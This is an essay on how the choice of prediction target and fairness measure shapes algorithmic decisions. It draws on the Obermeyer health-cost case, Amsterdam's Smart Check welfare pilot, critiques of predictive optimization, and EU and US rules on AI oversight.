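Before researchers can run a benchmark or a trial, somebody has to decide what counts as a good result. Selbst and colleagues describe narrow frames mostly as traps for well-meaning designers, but a narrow frame can also suit the people who choose it. For example, a company whose customers pay for accurate predictions may have little reason to find out whether the predictions help anyone.

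### From a vague aim to a target

Machine learning needs a *target variable*, the recorded quantity that the software learns to predict. If nobody has recorded what the designers care about, they use a *proxy*, something measurable they hope will stand in for it. An employer who wants "good" salespeople might settle for people with high predicted sales.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a real case. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American company. One of its subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The definition of a good lead then changed several times:

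1. It was someone who would bring the dealer business.
2. It became someone whom a dealer would finance.
3. Dealers had different rules, so it became someone whom that particular dealer would finance. But few dealers told the company whom they had approved.
4. Credit scores affect dealers' decisions, so it became someone with a high credit score. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges.
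5. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so it became someone with a score above 500.

The resulting models were at best slightly better than a coin flip, partly because many people had scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cut-off. The company halted the project. A business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, which was a problem with the fifth definition, not the original aim.

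Most of these steps were reasonable given the data the staff had. Passi and Barocas found that people in such projects rarely think explicitly about ethics when they choose a target. None of the five definitions includes whether the loan would be good for the borrower, and an auditor who compared the finished model's error rates across groups wouldn't have discovered this omission.

Other narrow targets are deliberate. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. In an example that Passi and Barocas quote, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would cover a poor student's full tuition and splits it among four wealthier students, who pay the rest themselves. The university gains $240,000 over four years. It set out to raise money, and its predictions help it do so.

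### Health costs as a stand-in for need

Some American health systems use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one widely used tool chose patients by predicting how much their care would cost. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than equally sick white patients.

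Suppose care costs $2,000 a year for each of a white patient's chronic illnesses and $1,500 for each of a Black patient's, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000. (These figures are invented.) With c for the cut-off and a for the cost per illness, a patient gets in if

number of illnesses ≥ c/a

A white patient therefore needs six illnesses and a Black patient needs eight. The cost predictions are exactly right for both, so the tool would pass a test of accuracy and a test of whether it was equally accurate for each group. The real tool also predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. Yet Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients the tool rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3%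 more chronic illnesses than white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that changing the prediction target from spending to a more direct measure of medical need made the selection both fairer and more accurate. The data already included each patient's active chronic conditions, so the designers could have chosen a better target from the start.

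Whether using cost was a mistake depends on the aim. Cost is a poor proxy if a hospital wants to help its sickest patients, but an insurer that wants to find its most expensive customers may care about cost itself. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so other hospitals' tools may not have the same fault. Even after the repair, the programme ranks people by need rather than by how much the extra care would help them.

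### What clinicians and developers want to know

People who build medical AI and people who use it can also disagree about what makes a tool good. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to prioritise performance metrics, as research publishing standards encouraged them to. The clinicians wanted to know what to do with a result, when the tool didn't apply, and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. Some saw little value in a tool that merely repeated their own reasoning from the same facts.

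One expert said that doctors know a higher AUC is better, but that most probably assume it applies equally to every patient. A tool can have a high AUC overall and still predict badly for one kind of patient, so a doctor who knew only that number could easily trust the tool too much.

A clinician described entering an age of 70 into the software for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a more vigorous patient might respond to treatment. This might give a better estimate or a worse one. Developers who test the software on patients' true ages can't tell which, because they haven't tested this way of using it.

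The interviews illustrate these differences but can't show how common they are. Only 8 of the 26 invited clinicians took part, and all eight worked in an academic hospital or specialised institute. In the original interviews, the researchers also asked what information clinicians needed about AI, not how they would judge its success.

### Amsterdam's plan for a fair welfare check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is harder to criticise than a project that never considered the people it would affect, because the city did much of what critics of narrow frames recommend. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, tells the project's history.

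When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can request bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing software to do the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

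The developers used a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Its inputs were 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and did not include gender, nationality or age. It flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56.

The city had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by an investigative news organisation, gives the first model's results:

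| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The measures conflict for the same reason as in the COMPAS dispute, which is that the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants really warranted investigation. City staff made those judgements, though, so part of the gap may come from how they treated the two groups.

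The developers then adjusted how much the model learned from each kind of case. Among people who had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western nationals and more to Western nationals, and they did the reverse among people who had not. This nearly equalised the share of Western and non-Western applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

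The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before installing such a tool. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the adjusted model was less biased than them overall and 20% more accurate.

### Approval from experts, refusal from recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and later removed age and some other facts from the model in response to the council's criticism.

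In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data in this way was disproportionate. The city used the advice to improve the software but went ahead anyway. Elected city councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

The software screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's public entry in the Algorithm Register, an employee checked each flag before a full investigation began. Lighthouse Reports found that the software mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed one. The bias had also reversed: women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly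 flagged than non-Dutch ones.

According to a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, a site about the city's research, the software appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on accuracy. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, which is a reason to prefer its version, though the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

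The accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the software flagged 160 people, half of them wrongly. A 22% gap would then mean about 44 wrongly flagged women and 36 men, and a difference of eight could easily be chance. The number of flags is invented, but it would have been hard to tell from a pilot of this size whether the software discriminated.

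The model performed poorly partly because its training data led it to flag far too many people. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have corrected the number of flags, but says the reversed bias is harder to explain.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain the software didn't discriminate. The project's managers had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased.

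### What kind of error Amsterdam made

Model-level tests helped the city at first by exposing the original bias before the software affected anyone. Only by running a pilot did the city learn that these tests poorly predicted how the adjusted model would handle new applications. This supports the view that a prediction tool is a change of policy and should be tested in use.

Their view also explains a weakness of the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the software fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. (MIT Technology Review reports that a person reviewed each application at the same time, but this may refer to the later checks.) If the city had randomly assigned applications to the software or to a caseworker, it would have learned more from the same 1,600 people.

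Smart Check may have failed because of two fixable problems, unsuitable training data and a badly chosen cut-off, and one small pilot can't rule that out. But the Participation Council's main objection would apply even to a perfect predictor, because it concerned whether the city should search everyone's data for a small number of fraudulent applications.

Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser who also opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, and other advocates thought the real problems were constant paperwork, officials' distrust and benefits that didn't keep up with prices.

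The city did consider the people around the software. It consulted them and tested its own staff. But it had chosen its aim about two years before it asked welfare recipients, and it treated their refusal as advice on how to build the tool. Going ahead was a political choice that a wider test would not have settled.

### The case for refusing to build

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that governments and companies should presume predictive optimization to be illegitimate. They define it as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about those people based on the predictions. They examined eight prominent examples, including COMPAS, and found at least partial evidence for seven objections in every case.

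Smart Check isn't a perfect fit for the definition, since it estimated whether an application already had a problem. Most of the objections apply to it anyway:

| Objection | In Smart Check |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | An investigation can delay money that an applicant needs |
| The target differs from what people care about | The city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was a subjective label |
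| The training data differ from the cases in use | Over half of past cases warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged about 7% of people |
| People's lives are hard to predict | The journalists found it no better than caseworkers in the pilot |
| Adjusting the software can't fix unequal performance | Reducing one gap widened others |
| Letting people contest results uses up the savings | The model was explainable, but staff still had to recheck its flags |
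| People change their behaviour to get a better score | The pilot was too short to tell |

Wang and colleagues also reject the umbrella argument more strongly than other critics do. They say they found no real problem in which someone could choose the best intervention without studying cause and effect. If they are right, developers can never assume that an accurate forecast is enough.

To show how strange these tools can be, Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents and 10% more licensed teenagers. In the scenario, families then move to wealthy neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, parents can't plan when a child will be able to drive, and teenagers who pass drive less carefully because they believe they are safe. Wang and colleagues think people accept similar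 tools elsewhere only because they are used to them. The example illustrates their objections well, but it isn't evidence for them, because they invented the consequences too.

Ben Green makes a related argument about criminal courts in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020). Reformers hoped that risk scores would make decisions more objective and send fewer people to jail. Green argues that officials still use discretion at many points and that scores don't guarantee less jailing, which fits what happened in Kentucky. He also warns that scores can make an unjust system look neutral, and so make deeper reform harder. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about social services, where prediction tools can make the budget cuts that keep help scarce look legitimate.

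Courts can also refuse to allow a system. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the law behind SyRI didn't strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. The court weighed the system's purpose against its intrusion on everyone it covered, though a more accurate model might have changed that balance.

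Wang and colleagues want developers to have to show that a tool isn't harmful, instead of leaving campaigners to prove harm. They don't call for a ban on every such tool. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, offer questions about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it, which a team could answer in writing before it starts. At present, outsiders seldom get to check the answers. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few independent evaluations cover systems that governments use in employment and welfare.

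### The process that refusal leaves in place

Amsterdam's decision illustrates the problem with placing the burden of proof only on the AI system. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls it "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to a process with biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

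Written rules can also be poor. Liu and colleagues describe research by Johnson and Zhang on how agencies decide who gets housing vouchers. The agencies' priority categories reflected a loose mix of values, such as ties to the local community and old ideas about who deserves help, and no one had specified what the vouchers were supposed to achieve. Johnson and Zhang therefore see an advantage in prediction tools, because their designers at least have to name an outcome.

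Wang and colleagues reply that agencies can test and improve their rules without machine learning. A well-designed formula that staff can work out by hand is often about as accurate as a complex model. This is a good reason to compare a new tool with a simple formula as well as with current practice, but it doesn't justify keeping a bad process that nobody has tested.

There is still some reason to demand more of software, because a faulty rule can affect everybody at once, as Robodebt did, while a biased caseworker affects only the applications they handle. But the amount of harm depends on the process as well as the tool, so an agency that refuses a tool should test its existing process. In Amsterdam, a second caseworker could screen a sample of applications without seeing the first one's decision. The city could also investigate fewer people, which requires no software.

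### What the rules put inside the frame

Laws can force organisations to test things they would otherwise ignore, but the laws also leave things out. Lighthouse Reports notes that since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a bias audit before they can screen workers with AI. A product could pass such an audit and still, like the hiring tools Narayanan criticises, be unable to identify good workers. One of the Dutch clinicians had a similar complaint about Europe's rules for medical devices, and said they cover privacy and reliability but don't require clinical validation like the phased trials for new drugs.

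The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, draws a wider frame. It treats software that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for welfare as high-risk, which would probably include a tool like Smart Check. Three of its duties concern how people use such systems:

- **Human oversight.** Developers must design the system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.
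- **Deployers.** An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must monitor how the system works.
- **Fundamental-rights assessment.** Before first use, public bodies and some private ones must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and what they will do if it does.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring.

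These duties require an organisation to consider its staff and the people affected, but not to compare results with and without the system or to show that it needed one. Amsterdam had already carried out a human rights assessment, written instructions to prevent automation bias and planned staff training, and none of these steps ruled out going ahead. The project stopped because of the pilot's results and because an official was willing to act on them.

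Green's second argument is about the oversight duty itself. He reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they rely on abilities people mostly lack, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring oversight may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the person supervising it. The evidence on overrides is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode their tool, but the hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors.

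Green's remedy fits both findings. Before using a tool, an agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the oversight the agency plans works in practice. The public would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. In Amsterdam, a process like this would have given people such as members of the Participation Council a chance to stop the project before the city had spent most of the money.

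The main US federal proposals of late 2026 focus on the developer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One would require approval before the most advanced models are released, and another would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

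This frame makes sense for faults that arise in training and could do harm wherever people use the model. It helps much less when a simple risk score flags someone's welfare application, because the fault may lie in the agency's choice of target or in what its staff do next. The proposals wouldn't override stronger state laws, so states could still regulate those uses.
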